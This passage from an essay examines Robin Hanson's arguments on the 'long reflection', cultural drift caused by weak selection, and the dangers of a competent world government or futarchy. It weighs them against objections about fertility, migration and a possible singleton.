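Hanson has the same fear about temporary bans. Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. Its proposed length ranges from centuries to perhaps a million years. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson calls the proposal "spectacularly bad", fearing that a regime strong enough to hold everyone back for so long might never lift its restrictions.

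Some people would see a strict limit as wise. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that a galaxy full of independent groups would eventually produce something that could destroy all of them, such as hostile self-replicating machines. Even if each group were very unlikely to do this, the chances would add up over time, so only extremely effective government could make expansion safe. Hanson and JordanStone agree that one failure among many colonies could be decisive, though Hanson's imagined authorities worry about a colony escaping their control rather than destroying everyone.

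### Too little selection

In his recent work on "cultural drift", Hanson argues that selection is now too weak to stop our values from going wrong. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which Bostrom shared, that selection would be too strong for our values to survive.

*Our Big Oops*, his main statement of the argument in 2025, compares a culture to a car. A driver stays on the road only if the speed, the bends and the steering delay all stay within limits. Cultures similarly need enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in their surroundings and with the changes they make to themselves.

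Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. Their surroundings changed slowly, and war, famine and disease were common. When a culture adopted habits that weakened it, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, nation states have merged these cultures into a few hundred, and a worldwide elite has largely merged those into one. The economy now doubles in less than 20 years, activists win admiration for changing customs, and cultures rarely die.

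To see why this might matter, suppose a culture begins with habits that suit its circumstances and takes one step in a random direction every generation. After 100 generations it will typically be about 10 steps from where it began, and after 400 about 20. If there are many cultures and neighbours keep replacing those that stray, most will remain close to the starting point. A single world culture would keep drifting, because it has no neighbours to replace it.

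Hanson thinks technology and business practice still improve quickly, because firms and inventors can try new methods one at a time. He sees drift as a problem for norms that individuals can't easily change alone, because others would disapprove. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, an outside summary, traces this to an analogy with biology in which evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and a world with one culture is like a genus with one species.

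Hanson's best evidence for drift is falling fertility. He also lists rising mental illness, drug addiction, tangled laws and excessive spending on medicine and education, but these have many possible causes and he doesn't show that drift is the main one. If present trends continue, he expects population and the economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling every 20 years, would then take over. He expects their descendants to become rich and peaceful too, and then to drift as well.

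In a 2024 Overcoming Bias post, Hanson admits that he came close to this argument in the dream time essay. He had seen that variety and selection had fallen, but had missed how fast cultures were changing themselves and how painful it might be to bring selection back. His recent posts are no more optimistic. He opened one on 15 October 2026 by warning that civilizations may keep falling and rising unless we find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

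The possible cures for cultural drift are unpleasant. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* includes among them a return to premodern levels of poverty or war, and letting capitalism decide cultural matters such as marriage. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson is a little more hopeful if human-level AI or uploads arrive before our civilization falls. They would bring strong competition, but would help with drift only if they were free to develop their own cultures.

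### A government that works too well

A world government would normally make cultural drift worse, because it would remove the last rivals that might replace a failing culture. Hanson used to think this danger was distant, since existing forms of government are too clumsy to manage a whole world for long, but he changed his mind because of futarchy, his own best-known proposal.

Under "futarchy", voters or their representatives choose measurable goals, and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. Hanson believes futarchy could be far more competent than present governments, and some organizations have begun small trials of it. But in *Beware Competent World Govt* he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents content. Such a government might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while its contented population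 shrank towards extinction.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that past societies may have stayed adaptive partly because their governments were too weak to suppress competition. Yet he says he can't think of a more promising solution to drift than futarchy. Places that gave it good goals could reverse their decline, and places that gave it bad ones would fail faster. In the long run the successes would replace the failures, though the transition might be painful.

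That answer works only if there is more than one society. If a single futarchy ruled the world and chose badly, no better-governed society could replace it. Hanson's objection is therefore narrower than a general dislike of government. He says he is sceptical on practical grounds, because he thinks coordination problems are less severe, and existing governments less competent, than most people suppose.

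### Fitness is still not goodness

The obvious reply is that a "maladaptive" value may be good. Hanson lists more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war and domination, among the changes that drift may have brought. Many people would call that progress, even if it meant having fewer descendants. Bostrom objected to selection because it might remove such things.

Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who wants their lineage to achieve something in the distant future must first make sure it survives until then. This is true, but it only makes survival necessary for achieving other goals and is no reason to treat survival as the only goal.

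How much a culture must give up to survive depends on its rivals. At 1.5 children per woman, a population with no immigration shrinks to under 4% of its size in ten generations. At about 2.1 it stays level, which is enough if nobody else is growing. But if half the world has 2.1 children per woman and the other half has three, the first half's share falls below 3% in ten generations. A singleton that limited the second group's growth would let the first survive without copying it. The case for a singleton is strongest here, because a culture would only need to sustain itself rather than outgrow everyone else.

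A singleton could also preserve some competition, and with it the variety Hanson values, without permitting war. It might let cities and cultures try different customs, allow people to leave those that fail, and forbid only conquest and runaway growth. The probe enforcers Forethought proposed for space follow the same pattern. They are modelled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

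Competition this gentle may not select for the right things. People move where they would like to live, which may be in rich cities with few children. Migration could then favor the habits that Hanson thinks are leading the world into decline. Harsher selection would let failing cultures disappear, but a humane government would probably step in to save them.

The rulers of a world government might also stop allowing experiments that embarrassed them, since Hanson thinks world elites already block many harmless experiments without one. A machine that enforced the founders' rules could take that decision away from the rulers, but it would also preserve any mistakes the founders had made. Hanson suspects that our culture has been drifting for well over a century.
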